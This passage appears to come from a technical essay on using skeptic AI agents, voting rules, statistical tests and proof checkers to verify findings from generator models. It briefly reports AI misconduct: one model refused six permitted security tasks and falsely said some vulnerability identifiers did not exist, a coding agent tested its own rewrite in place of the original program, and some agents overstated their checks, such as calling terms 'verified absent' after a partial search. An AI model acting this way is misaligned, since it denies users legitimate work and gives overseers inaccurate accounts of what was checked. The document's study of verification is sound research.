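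Whether to show the skeptic the original request is a separate question from whether to show it the generator's reasoning. A skeptic that doesn't know what the user asked for can't tell whether something is missing, and may invent requirements, as the models in Mahmud's hardware study did. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reports that withholding the request raised F1 by 3.0 points for the weakest of three reviewers and 2.2 for the middle one, and lowered it by 0.2 for the strongest. Song did not test whether these differences were significant, and the weakest reviewer's gain shrinks to 0.9 if failed sessions count as zero. This evidence is too weak to justify withholding the request, since it defines what a correct result is.

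### Refute-or-Promote

Agarwal's *Refute-or-Promote* is the most detailed published account of skeptics at work on real software. The campaign lasted 31 days and covered seven targets. Agarwal ran it alone, alongside a full-time job, for about $250 in subscription fees. In its final form the procedure has four stages:

| Stage | Agents arguing that the defect is real | Skeptics | What the skeptics see |
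|---|---|---|---|
| A | One | Two | Only the claim |
| B | Two, one fully informed and one starting fresh | Three, one of them from a higher tier | One sees all the earlier analysis, one only the claim, and the higher-tier one a selective summary |
| C | None | A practical test, then skeptics who challenge the severity rating | The test result |
| D | None | At least one critic from another model family | A short summary and the places in the code to start from |

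A refutation in stage A has to cite the code. The advocates are there because a real defect can look harmless until someone works out how it could matter. In stage B, the fully informed skeptic can attack the details of the argument, while the one that sees only the claim can't be swayed by them. Agarwal treats disagreement from an agent that started fresh as more informative than agreement among agents that have all read the same analysis.

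Stage C required someone to trigger the defect in a test. If Agarwal's computer couldn't run the test, agents rented a cloud machine. A candidate with a strong theoretical case but no successful test could still move to stage D provisionally, marked as unconfirmed. The skeptics in stage C also lowered the severity rating in eight of the nine cases that Agarwal measured, so even the real defects had usually been reported as more severe than they were.

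The critic in stage D rejected about five candidates that had survived every earlier stage. If it refuted only part of a claim, the candidate went back to an earlier stage for revision. In the campaign on libfuse, a library for building file systems, OpenAI's coding agent Codex found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that Claude agents had approved, as well as three bugs they had missed. Models from one family tend to make the same mistakes, which a critic from another family may not share.

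According to Agarwal, stage A removed about 63% of about 171 candidates, and stage B removed about 42% of the rest. That leaves about 37, and the final count was about 36, so the last two stages should have removed about one candidate between them. But the stage D critic alone rejected five. The numbers don't fit because some campaigns added new candidates partway through and Agarwal merged the counts afterwards. Agarwal also assigned the rejections to stages in retrospect, and no second person checked the assignments. The percentages therefore can't show which stage is most useful. The first stage in any such sequence would probably reject the most candidates, since the obviously wrong ones haven't been removed yet.

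Two later campaigns, on lcms2 and the encryption library wolfSSL, used the settled procedure from the start. The pipeline rejected 25 of 30 candidates (83%), close to the 79% for the whole project. With so few candidates, the 95% confidence interval is about 66% to 93%.

### How the checks failed

The false OpenSSL finding came from an early campaign, before the four stages existed. All ten reviewers made the same assumption about how the program would treat a well-formed message. The assumption was true of the original message but false of the altered ones an attacker would send. The instance that refuted the finding ran three test cases, and the program responded identically in the two that should have differed.

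Agarwal partly blames a habit carried over from another project, a review of the C++ language standard, which relied on reasoning about the text because there was nothing to run. The agents then reasoned about OpenSSL in the same way, although they could have tested it at any time. Because of this failure, the later procedure requires a practical test.

The lcms2 case had the opposite problem. The reviewers rejected the flaw because the file needed to trigger it seemed too large for anyone to deliver in practice. They had assumed, without checking, that no smaller file would work. Agarwal overrode them and had another agent search for one, which it found. A refutation can be untested too, so the judge should ask what evidence supports it before dropping the original claim.

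A practical test can also mislead. In the wolfSSL campaign, a test program appeared to confirm that the library leaked information, but the program had detected the result of its own calculation. Agarwal then required tests to measure the target's behaviour. The coding agent in Farrag's study made a related mistake when it ran its own rewrite of a program instead of the original.

A skeptic can catch such tests by running them on a case where the fault can't occur, such as a version of the library without the suspect function. If the test still reports a leak, it is measuring something else. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write checking programs, lets an agent see whether its checker can distinguish solutions the agent wrote to pass from ones it wrote to fail.

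The campaign offers only scattered evidence about whether a skeptic's tier matters. Three mid-tier agents read the same specification for wolfSSL and all got the order of some bytes wrong. A higher-tier skeptic caught the mistake, but it had also started with a fresh context, so either difference could explain its success. In the OpenSSL case, the higher-tier arbiter wrongly agreed with the others.

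Model tier also affected which tasks the agents would do. Agents refused six of about 940 delegated security tasks outright, and all six refusals came from Claude Sonnet, the cheaper model, rather than Claude Opus. In two of them, Sonnet wrongly claimed that certain vulnerability identifiers did not exist. An automated pipeline has to record a refusal as a missing check. Otherwise, a finding could pass without the skeptic having examined it. The scoring in Song's follow-up study at first had the same error, counting 14 sessions that had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output as reviews that found no faults.

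The real defects that maintainers accepted show that the method can work, but not which parts are necessary. Agarwal never removed one element to see what changed, and nobody measured the keep rate. The procedure also evolved during the campaign, and the targets differed greatly. About 15 agents found two registered vulnerabilities in libfuse, while more than 80 found none in Chrome. A single operator with relevant expertise chose the targets, wrote 56 rules in response to failures in OpenSSL, and decided which rejections to override.

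### Evidence and tools

A skeptic that isn't shown the generator's reasoning can still be shown the evidence, and it usually does better with more access to the thing the claim is about. OpenAI researchers who trained a code reviewer found that it caught more real faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that the reviewer performed significantly better with the whole codebase than with only the changed lines. A change can look correct by itself and still break a function elsewhere that depends on the old behaviour.

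To test a claim about an action, the skeptic should be able to inspect the result directly. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier for agents that operate a computer. After the agent finishes, the verifier chooses its own checks on the machine or a saved copy of it, and uses each result to decide what to inspect next. It stops when it has settled the essential requirements or used up its budget, and it can abstain if the evidence is insufficient. Checking requirements about what changed may require a record of the machine's earlier state, which the operator has to save before the agent starts.

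*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that each task may need its own test environment, and that tests can be brittle or fail to distinguish good patches from bad ones. Judging a patch without running anything takes less work but is less reliable, and surface features such as style can influence the verdict. An operator can combine the two, as Agarwal did, by having skeptics read the code first and running the practical test only on the candidates that survive.

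The test should come last because it can overrule any amount of agreement, but a pass covers only the conditions that the skeptic tried. *Analysis that cross-examines itself*, from the maker of Binary Ninja, a tool for analysing compiled programs, gives an example. One agent concludes that a program sets itself to run whenever the computer restarts. A second agent, using a different model and different tools, confirms that the relevant instruction is there but doesn't test what happens when the user lacks administrator rights. The finding is recorded as verified, with that condition marked as untested. This is a vendor's illustration, not evidence of accuracy, but an analyst can see from the record what remains to be checked.

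### Fields without an executable test

Many findings can't be tested by running a program, but an operator can still look for a check whose result doesn't depend on how convincing the finding sounds.

If the finding comes from data, the skeptic needs the raw data and a description of the method so that it can repeat the analysis. It should write its own calculation, because rerunning the generator's script would reproduce any error in it. In the shop example, it could count distinct order numbers instead of lines. It should also check whether the result depends on one choice or one batch of data. The first version of *Cross-Context Review* stated that its ranking of the four conditions held in all three runs. When Song recalculated the scores, the new session with only the text ranked first in only one run. Leaving out the suspect run then removed two of the three claimed advantages.

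If the finding relies on a publication, the skeptic should open it. The same paper went through two rounds of review by fresh AI sessions while Song was drafting it. The first round found 15 errors in its numbers, logic and structure but did not check the references. The second focused on the references and found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of 15 entries. The published version still attributed two figures to another study that does not contain them. Confirming that a source exists is quick and can be automated, but it would not catch this last error, so the skeptic also has to find the passage and compare it with the claim.

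To test a claim that something does not exist, a skeptic needs to search more widely than the generator did. *ask your ai to refute you not to review you* (2026) describes a search for a set of terms in a large archive. The author looked only where the terms seemed likely to be, found none, and recorded them as "verified absent", a claim about the whole archive. When a panel of four agents was told to prove the work wrong, one found counterexamples within minutes. A skeptic given the list of places already searched might have repeated the mistake.

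Independent implementations of a written specification can help a skeptic test findings about it. In the C++ project, Agarwal's agents submitted 587 small test programs to several compilers, which translate C++ code into a form a computer can run. When the compilers disagreed, at least one was wrong or the standard was unclear, and someone could consult the text to find out which. Agreement is weaker evidence because the compilers' developers may have misread a passage in the same way.

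Some questions can be settled only by people who know the field. Several agents from one model family confirmed a supposed defect in the C++ standard that was actually a deliberate decision, recorded only in a list of changes between two versions of a proposal. The pipeline caught this error, but it could not have done so if nobody had written the decision down. The committee and editors responsible for the standard made the final check on the C++ findings, accepting one substantive defect and merging five editorial corrections.

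Experts have little time, so the skeptic should reduce what they have to read. A committee member may be able to answer "Is this behaviour intended?" in a minute, whereas reviewing the whole report could take an afternoon. Until someone answers, the finding should stay marked as uncertain, with the question attached.

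## Scoring whether a claim has survived

After a skeptic reports, the operator has to decide whether the finding survives and how far to trust it. In the first section's example, the skeptic had a keep rate *k* of 0.90 and a catch rate *c* of 0.85. Surviving that skeptic multiplied the odds that a finding was true by *k* / (1 − *c*), or 6, which raised a base rate of 20% to a precision of 60%. An operator who needs higher precision might use three skeptics, but the benefit depends on the voting rule and on how often the skeptics make the same mistakes.

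### Three skeptics

Suppose the three skeptics err independently, so that among true findings, and likewise among false ones, one skeptic's verdict doesn't help predict another's. If one refutation is enough to drop a finding, a false finding survives only when all three skeptics miss the fault, which happens about 0.3% of the time (0.15³). The multiplier becomes 6³, or 216, and precision rises to 98%. But only about 73% of true findings (0.9³) now survive all three skeptics.

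If two of the three must refute a finding to drop it, 97% of true findings survive and so do 6% of false ones. The multiplier is 16 and precision is 80%. Here are the results for 100 findings, of which 20 are true:

| Rule | True findings that survive | False findings that survive | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skeptic | 18.0 | 12.0 | 60% |
| Three independent skeptics, one refutation drops the finding | 14.6 | 0.3 | 98% |
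| Three independent skeptics, two refutations needed | 19.4 | 4.9 | 80% |
| Three independent skeptics, three refutations needed | 20.0 | 30.9 | 39% |
| Three skeptics with identical errors, any of these rules | 18.0 | 12.0 | 60% |
| Three skeptics with partly shared errors, one refutation drops the finding | 15.3 | 2.6 | 85% |

In the last row, two skeptics copy the third's verdict on one finding in five, and all three err independently on the rest. Under the strictest rule, this overlap lets through nine times as many false findings as full independence would. When two refutations are needed, it lowers precision only from 80% to 75%. The strictest rule is the most sensitive to shared errors because its high precision depends on three skeptics rarely missing the same fault.

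The strict rule also works only if skeptics rarely reject sound work. In Mahmud's hardware study, the model that rejected the most correct modules kept 41% of them, and three independent skeptics with that rate would keep 7% under the strict rule. An operator might still accept losing many sound findings when they are proposals to delete data. For bug reports, where a lost finding may be a real vulnerability, requiring two refutations is usually better.

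Copies of one model share far more than a fifth of their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between votes in single-model juries at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) gives a formula, which it credits to Bay and Yearick, for the effective number of independent votes among *n* votes with correlation *ρ*: *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). At a correlation of 0.7, ten votes are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and a thousand are worth hardly any more.

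### What voting achieves in practice

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested voting on comments that models write to help students fix faulty programs. Human experts labelled six models' comments on 366 programs as valid or invalid, and 14 models then judged the same comments. These judges accepted nearly everything. Most caught fewer than 25% of the invalid comments, and a majority vote caught 19.2%.

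Majority voting can't make up for judges like these. It catches more errors than a single judge only when each judge is more likely than not to catch an error, and below that threshold it catches fewer. If three independent judges each catch 25% of false findings, a majority will reject only 16% of them.

Jain and colleagues therefore proposed a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least 4 of the 14 judges do. This raised the catch rate to 30.9%, with a keep rate of 95.5%. The multiplier is still only 1.4, which raises a base rate of 20% to 26%. One of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a multiplier of 1.8 on its own. It caught 53.5% of the invalid comments but kept only 83.8% of the valid ones, losing more than three times as many valid comments as the veto did.

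Jain and colleagues used the experts' labels to choose the threshold of four, because it gave the best estimate of the share of each model's comments that were valid. An operator who wants to filter individual findings might need a different threshold, and would need labelled findings to choose it. The veto also treats a missing answer as acceptance. Nearly 10% of the judges' answers were unusable, which did little harm because more than nine in ten comments were valid. If most findings were false, missing answers would let more false findings survive.

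Their other proposal uses the judges' error rates directly. If a share *s* of all findings survives, then *s* = *bk* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*), and an operator who knows *k* and *c* can solve for the base rate *b*:

*b* = (*s* − (1 − *c*)) / (*k* − (1 − *c*))

In the example, 30 of 100 findings survived, so *b* = (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.20. Jain and colleagues fitted a version of this equation to all the judges at once. The largest error in the resulting estimates was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 with the veto. The calculation estimates how many findings are true but can't identify which ones.

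Other studies show that panels fail because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. *JuryProbe* (2026) had panels judge altered factual claims without reference documents. For two kinds of alteration, whole panels accepted a false claim about 3 and 18 times as often as they would if the models' errors were independent. GPT-4o had correctly rejected these claims, so the alterations were detectable.

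Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested more elaborate ways of voting. They asked five open models yes-or-no questions, 25 times each, and combined the answers by five rules, some of which gave more weight to confident answers or to answers the models expected to be popular. No rule consistently beat a single answer. On factual questions, taking the majority of one model's answers raised its accuracy from 74% to 80%, but three of the other four models gained nothing. On questions about events after the models' training, every rule did about as well as guessing.

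On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the combined models were right 5.7% of the time, far less often than coin flips would be. The exam's makers had excluded questions that leading models could answer, so such a low score is not typical. Still, a user who saw only the panel's votes would have had no warning that the majority was wrong on nearly every question.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026), however, reports that consensus among independently trained models can pick out correct solutions to reasoning problems better than process reward models, which are trained to grade each step. Consensus may work well there because such problems have many possible wrong answers. Models that make unrelated mistakes in a calculation will usually get different numbers, so agreement on one number is evidence that it is correct. A verdict on a finding has only two or three possible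 values, so skeptics that are wrong for unrelated reasons will still agree.

An operator can learn more by asking skeptics to work out a result themselves than by asking only for a verdict. Three skeptics may all answer "confirmed" to the claim about missing orders without counting anything. If each counts the missing orders without seeing the claimed figure, and all three get 14, their agreement is much less likely to be a coincidence. They could still share a mistake, such as counting header lines as orders.

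### Who rules on a refutation

When somebody can check an objection, the number of skeptics that raised it hardly matters. In Agarwal's OpenSSL case, ten reviewers confirmed the flaw, but one test refuted it. The operator therefore needs a judge that rules on the evidence for each objection.

The strictest test of a claim is a proof checker. *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write proofs in Lean. An agent stuck on a theorem may claim that it is false. The system then tries to prove the theorem's negation and, in parallel, to build a countermodel, which is a concrete case that satisfies every hypothesis but violates the conclusion. Either refutation counts only if Lean compiles it against the original definitions and hypotheses, which the agents can't change.

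An agent may also claim that a theorem can't be proved because its hypotheses leave out a necessary fact. MAESTRO tries to prove that fact from the hypotheses, and if it succeeds, it rejects the claim and continues with the proof. When no compiled proof supports a claim that a theorem is false or unprovable, MAESTRO reports the claim as unverified and doesn't treat the theorem as refuted. *h1* (2026) describes another Lean prover whose prompt includes a similar rule and gives "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" as an example of a fallacy.

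Checked refutations are useful even in a system used mainly to find proofs. The NTP4VC benchmark consists of 600 statements that must be true for certain real programs to be correct. With Claude Opus 5, MAESTRO proved 589 of them and showed that the other 11 were false. The same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, also proved 589, but its results didn't show whether the other 11 were false or just difficult.

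Even a checked refutation may concern a formal statement that nobody intended. In one of MAESTRO's programming tasks, two models wrote the standard push–relabel algorithm, which calculates the maximum flow through a network, and the code passed every test. An agent then found a network on which the code violated the specification, because the specification treated a connection listed twice differently from the textbook. MAESTRO sent the code back for repair, though a person might have blamed the specification instead.

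*Algebraic World Model* (2026) tested this limit by planting errors in formal models of games. The Lean procedure rejected all 12 invalid proof certificates. A separate audit flagged six theorems that held only because their premises could never be satisfied or because they covered no starting positions. Neither check detected the researchers' changes to the rules of the game or theorems that concerned the wrong goal.

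Most findings have no formal statement, but the judge's question can be almost as narrow. If a skeptic objects that the 14 missing orders are in the database after all, a program can look them up by order number. If the judge has to be a model, it helps to ask about one point at a time and require a quotation. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ULTRADISCOVERY*, used a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, to decide whether agents' research notes stated particular conclusions. Each call gave the judge one criterion, did not identify the agent that had written the notes, and required it to quote the passage. On 51 examples labelled by three experts, the judge's agreement with them had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On whether the notes tied a conclusion to actual observations, kappa was 0.75.

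A good judge lets the operator use an aggressive skeptic without losing many true findings. Suppose the example's 20 true and 80 false findings go to a skeptic that raises sound objections to 90% of the false ones and unsound objections to 40% of the true ones (these rates are invented). If every objection counts, as it would with a judge that upholds them all, 12 true findings and 8 false ones survive. With a judge that upholds 95% of sound objections and 10% of unsound ones, about 19 true findings and 12 false ones survive. Precision hardly changes, at 62% instead of 60%, but the operator loses one true finding instead of eight.

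### POPPER: adding up uncertain tests

Some tests provide evidence about a claim without settling it. If a gene influences the production of a protein, its activity should probably rise and fall with that of related genes, but this pattern can also arise by chance. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system that combines several such tests while limiting the risk of accepting a false finding.

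Despite its name, POPPER doesn't try to refute the finding. It tries to refute the null hypothesis, which is the claim that there is no effect, and accepts the finding if it succeeds. If it fails, the finding is unconfirmed but not refuted. The procedure has five steps:

1. A design agent derives a testable implication of the finding. For "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", one test was whether ZAP70's activity correlates with that of related genes across tissues. The agent sees which datasets exist and what their columns are called, but not the data.
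2. Another model call checks that the test is relevant. If the gene really has no effect, the test should have nothing to find. POPPER discards proposals that fail this check.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis, and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were nothing to find.
4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value, a number that measures evidence against the null hypothesis. The formula is *e* = *κp*^(*κ* − 1), where *κ* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *κ* = 0.5 this becomes *e* = 0.5 / √*p*.
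5. It multiplies the e-values together and accepts the finding once the product reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the highest acceptable rate of false acceptance. For a rate of 10%, the threshold is 10. If the product is still too low, POPPER designs another test, until it reaches a set maximum.

Suppose the first test gives *p* = 0.05 and the second *p* = 0.01. The e-values are 2.24 and 5.0, and their product is 11.2. This exceeds the threshold of 10, so POPPER accepts the finding. Neither test would have been enough alone, since a single test needs a p-value of 0.0025 or lower to reach 10. Any p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1, which reduces the product and counts against the finding.

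The threshold works because an e-value behaves like the payout of a fair bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the average of 0.5 / √*p* is exactly 1. A gambler who starts with one dollar and stakes everything on each of a series of fair bets has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching ten dollars. POPPER can therefore check the combined e-value after every test and stop at any point. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.10 doesn't give the same protection, because five independent tests of a false finding have a 41% chance of producing at least one.

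In the ZAP70 run, the first test gave *p* = 1 and halved the total to 0.5. The second gave *p* = 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the fourth gave *p* = 0.00047, for a final total of 30.8. That is half the total the three p-values would give on their own, which suggests that POPPER counted the failed test as *p* = 1. This is cautious, because a failed test can then only make acceptance harder.

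Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields and on two sets of hypotheses about genes. They made false versions by shuffling the data to remove any real relationship. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 and *α* at 10%, POPPER accepted 10.3% of the false hypotheses from published research and 63.8% of the true ones. On the gene sets, it accepted 8.2% and 8.5% of the false hypotheses and just under 60% of the true ones. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians who worked on one of the gene sets had similar error rates and took almost ten times as long, but the group was too small to show that POPPER is as good as an expert.

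The first set of results corresponds to a keep rate of 0.638 and a catch rate of 0.897, which gives a multiplier of 6.2. With a base rate of 20%, precision would be 61%, about the same as for the single skeptic in the example, so a 10% error rate doesn't mean that 90% of accepted findings are true.

The guarantee also depends on the agents working properly. Without the relevance check, the false acceptance rates on the gene sets rose to 34% and 30%, because POPPER counted "discoveries" unrelated to the hypothesis. With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses in one gene set. The formula was the same, but the tests and p-values that went into it were evidently invalid.

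Nor can an operator get the guarantee by asking skeptics how likely a finding is to be wrong and multiplying their answers. At least three of POPPER's assumptions would fail:

- **The p-values are valid.** When there is no effect, a p-value should be 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. Nothing makes a model's "5% chance that this is wrong" behave in that way.
- **Each test brings new evidence.** Every e-value has to be valid given all the results before it. If three skeptics read the same argument and each puts the chance of error at 5%, the product is 2.24³, or 11.2. This passes the threshold with one argument counted three times.
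- **The test is chosen before anyone sees its result.** A model that has already read the data can pick a test that it knows the finding will pass.

Huang and colleagues tried something close to this in a variant where a model estimated the strength of the evidence, instead of a formula converting the p-values. It accepted 15% of the false hypotheses from published research, and 2% and 18% of those in the two gene-set collections. It was therefore too lenient on two of the three collections and much too strict on the one where it accepted 2%.

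A skeptic's scores can yield a valid p-value if the operator has enough known false findings of the same kind. Suppose the skeptic scores 99 of them for plausibility, and 4 score at least as high as the new finding. Then *p* = (4 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.05. But it would not be valid to ask the same skeptic about the same evidence again and multiply the two p-values.

### Repeated rounds and counted contradictions

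Asking a skeptic to try again seems a cheap way to make survival mean more. *More Rounds, More Noise*, the study in which the generator's answers made no difference, also measured what a second round does. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 30 texts from *Cross-Context Review*, with their five planted errors each, either once or twice:

| Review | Planted errors found per text | False alarms per text | F1 |
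|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| Second round with the first round's questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 0.293 |
| Second round with questions and the author's answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |
| Second round in a fresh context | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |

In the version with answers, the second round added about one real error for every nine false alarms. Song attributes this to the pressure to report something new after the reviewer has found the obvious errors. In one case, a second round produced seven new objections. One was genuine, and the others included matters of style and hypothetical edge cases.

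The F1 scores exaggerate the damage from a second fresh round. Song's precision counts a repeated report of the same planted error as a mistake, and a fresh reviewer repeats much of what the first one found. If repeats are ignored, the averages in the table imply an F1 of about 0.41 for one round and 0.35 for two fresh ones. One round still scores higher, but by roughly half as much as the reported scores suggest. In a later paper, Song declines to rely on the conclusions of this unreviewed study. The later paper also describes the study as finding no improvement in recall, although the study reported that the share of planted errors found rose from 53% to 61%.

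False alarms are the main problem for someone checking a finding. If one refutation is enough to drop a finding and each round wrongly refutes 10% of true ones, only 35% of true findings survive ten independent rounds. An operator who keeps asking until the skeptic finds something will eventually refute almost anything. The rule must therefore set the number of rounds beforehand, and another round makes most sense when the skeptic has new material, such as a document or a test result.

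Separate reviews in parallel seem safer than successive rounds. When Song kept only the objections that appeared in at least two of three independent reviews, F1 was 0.393, slightly better than the 0.376 for one review. However, this takes three times as many calls, and Song reports no significance test for the difference.

Another approach is to count failed predictions. ULTRADISCOVERY is a simulated world in which an agent has 200 actions to work out why a system of machines keeps stalling. In one version, the agent gets help from extra model calls that maintain up to five rival explanations, each with a next step and a predicted result. After every action, a model call marks the explanations whose predictions the result contradicts, and an explanation is dropped at its second mark. Li, Zheng and colleagues took the general approach from POPPER but replaced its e-values with this count,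 because e-values need a statistical model of what would happen by chance.

The rule counts only contradicted predictions, so an explanation isn't penalized for being unconfirmed or for being rated implausible by a model. Allowing one contradiction also makes sense when a prediction might fail even though the explanation is correct, for example because of a mistake in deriving the prediction.

However, this protection weakens as the number of tests grows. If each test has a 10% chance of wrongly contradicting a true explanation, dropping explanations at the first contradiction would lose 27% of the true ones after three tests and 65% after ten. Dropping them at the second contradiction would lose 3% after three tests but 26% after ten, so a true explanation can be dropped just because it was tested more often. The number of contradictions allowed should depend on the number of tests and their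 reliability. If the finding is that a function works for every order number, one reproducible failure is enough to refute it.

In ULTRADISCOVERY, this procedure led to more experiments but not clearly to more discoveries. The number of episodes in which the agent never intervened in the world fell from 18 to 5 out of 39. Agents made an average of 0.26 more of the 18 possible discoveries with the procedure than without it, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.56. Periodic self-criticism gave a gain of 0.23 with about a twentieth as many extra model calls. The study didn't compare different numbers of permitted contradictions, so it offers no evidence that two is the right number.

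### Kill counts and stated confidence

A count of the findings a skeptic has rejected has the same weakness as the 79% rejection rate of Agarwal's pipeline, and it is easy to increase. With a second round that included the author's answers, Song's reviewer reported 63% more faults per text but found only 15% more of the planted errors. An operator who chose prompts by this count would end up with a skeptic that rejects nearly everything.

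The number of attacks a finding has survived is no better as a measure. A finding that survived 40 attempts may have passed 40 different tests, or one model may have missed the same fault 40 times. A more useful record includes what each attempt tested and what result would have refuted the finding.

A skeptic can state its confidence with every answer, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found stated confidence a poor guide to whether an answer is right. On the factual questions, choosing the most confident of a model's 25 answers changed accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points in either direction. On the expert questions, it made four of the five models less accurate, and the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B fell from 12% to 3%. Confidence tracked an answer's popularity among the models nearly as closely as it tracked correctness. These were open models from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may be better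 calibrated, but an operator would have to check that on findings already known to be true or false.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using the models' ability to predict one another's answers to flag risky questions, rather than to choose an answer by its expected popularity. A system could then send those questions to a search, a test or a person.

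## How the capability of generator and skeptic changes what is caught

The discussion of voting rules and odds multipliers so far has taken a skeptic's keep rate and catch rate as given, but both depend on which model wrote the findings as well as on which model checks them. An operator thinking of upgrading either model therefore needs to know how much the rates improve when a stronger model checks the same findings, and whether mistakes become harder for the same skeptic to catch when a stronger model writes the findings.

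### Fifteen models checking one another

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Variation in Verification*. GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters answered each of 4,444 questions 64 times. The questions, all with known answers, came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, college-level knowledge and everyday-language reasoning. Every model then judged answers from all 15 models, including itself, which gave 225 pairings. Each generator's sample for a question contained four correct and four incorrect answers wherever it had produced enough of both. Without this balancing, a strong generator's sample would have contained few mistakes to catch. The researchers told the models to judge impartially rather than try to refute the answers.

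The verifiers rejected correct answers more often on harder questions. Zhou and colleagues defined difficulty by how often the 15 models got a question right. As questions became easier, the keep rate rose steadily in all three subject areas, while the catch rate showed no clear trend. The verifiers' written reasoning suggests this happened because they tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they were judging. When they couldn't solve a question, they rejected correct answers that disagreed with their own wrong ones. On hard questions, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a mistake of this kind.

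This habit can make a verifier's verdicts worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always settles on the same wrong one. It rejects every correct answer and accepts the half of the wrong answers that match its own. Its keep rate is 0 and its catch rate is 0.5, so every answer it accepts is wrong. Zhou and colleagues give this explanation for verifiers scoring below chance on the hardest reasoning questions, some of which had only three options.

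Stronger generators' mistakes were harder to detect. To compare generators fairly, the researchers used only questions that every generator had got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. The same decline appeared in all three subject areas and with nearly all verifiers, while the keep rate rose slightly.

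The weaker generators' wrong solutions often contradicted themselves, contained arithmetic slips or stopped before reaching an answer. When GPT-4.1-mini searched nearly 99,000 wrong solutions for such surface errors, it found fewer in those from stronger generators. Stronger generators were more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, so nothing in the solution looked wrong.

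If 20% of findings are true and the skeptic keeps 90% of those, a drop in the catch rate from 0.68 to 0.17 lowers precision after checking from about 41% to 21%. Surviving the check then multiplies the odds that a finding is true by only 1.1, down from 2.8, so survival is almost no evidence of truth.

A stronger generator usually gets more things right, though, and this can outweigh the weaker check. If 60% of its findings are true, precision is 62% even with a catch rate of 0.17. The operator is better off than with the weak generator, but nearly all of the benefit comes from the generator, since the skeptic adds only two percentage points. The share of true findings may not rise, however, if the operator uses the stronger generator on harder problems.

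Checking helped weaker generators most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B's accuracy was 10.3 percentage points higher than Gemma2-9B's. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

Undetected errors do more damage when a system builds on its own findings. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) warns that in systems that produce proofs on a large scale, a weak verifier lets false lemmas pile up until they ruin the run. It recommends increasing the computing power used for verification along with that used for generation. The goal it sets for verification also suits skeptics in general: catch as many errors as possible while rejecting no more than a fixed share of valid work.

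### Did the generator's reasoning cause the drop?

Subtler mistakes may not fully explain the fall from 68% to 17%. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and may share errors. The verifiers also saw the full solutions, including the reasoning. In Tu and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught a far smaller share of the strong generator's wrong answers than of the weak one's when it saw their reasoning, but a larger share when it saw only the answers.

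The two generators got different questions wrong, so this comparison is less controlled than Zhou and colleagues' experiment. It still suggests that part of the drop comes from the strong model's persuasive reasoning. An operator can withhold that reasoning from the skeptic unless the finding is itself a proof.

### When a stronger verifier helps

Models that were better at solving questions were generally better at checking answers, but the relationship depended on the questions' difficulty. Zhou and colleagues measured checking by balanced accuracy, the average of the keep rate and the catch rate, where guessing scores 0.5. On questions of medium difficulty, which the models got right 40 to 50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own success rate at solving questions.

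On hard questions, greater ability improved verification much less. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one group of hard mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both checked solutions with a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. On the hardest knowledge and reasoning questions, stronger verifiers did no better than weaker ones.

A model that can solve a problem can still miss the flaw in another model's solution. On the easiest questions, solving ability no longer explained the differences between verifiers. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracies as verifiers differed by about 0.1.

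A strong verifier's advantage also shrank when the generator was strong. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B then gave similar results because neither caught many errors, and filtering answers with either one raised the share that were correct by at most 10 percentage points. An operator who sees a strong and a weak verifier perform equally should therefore check whether both are performing badly.

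### Newer models

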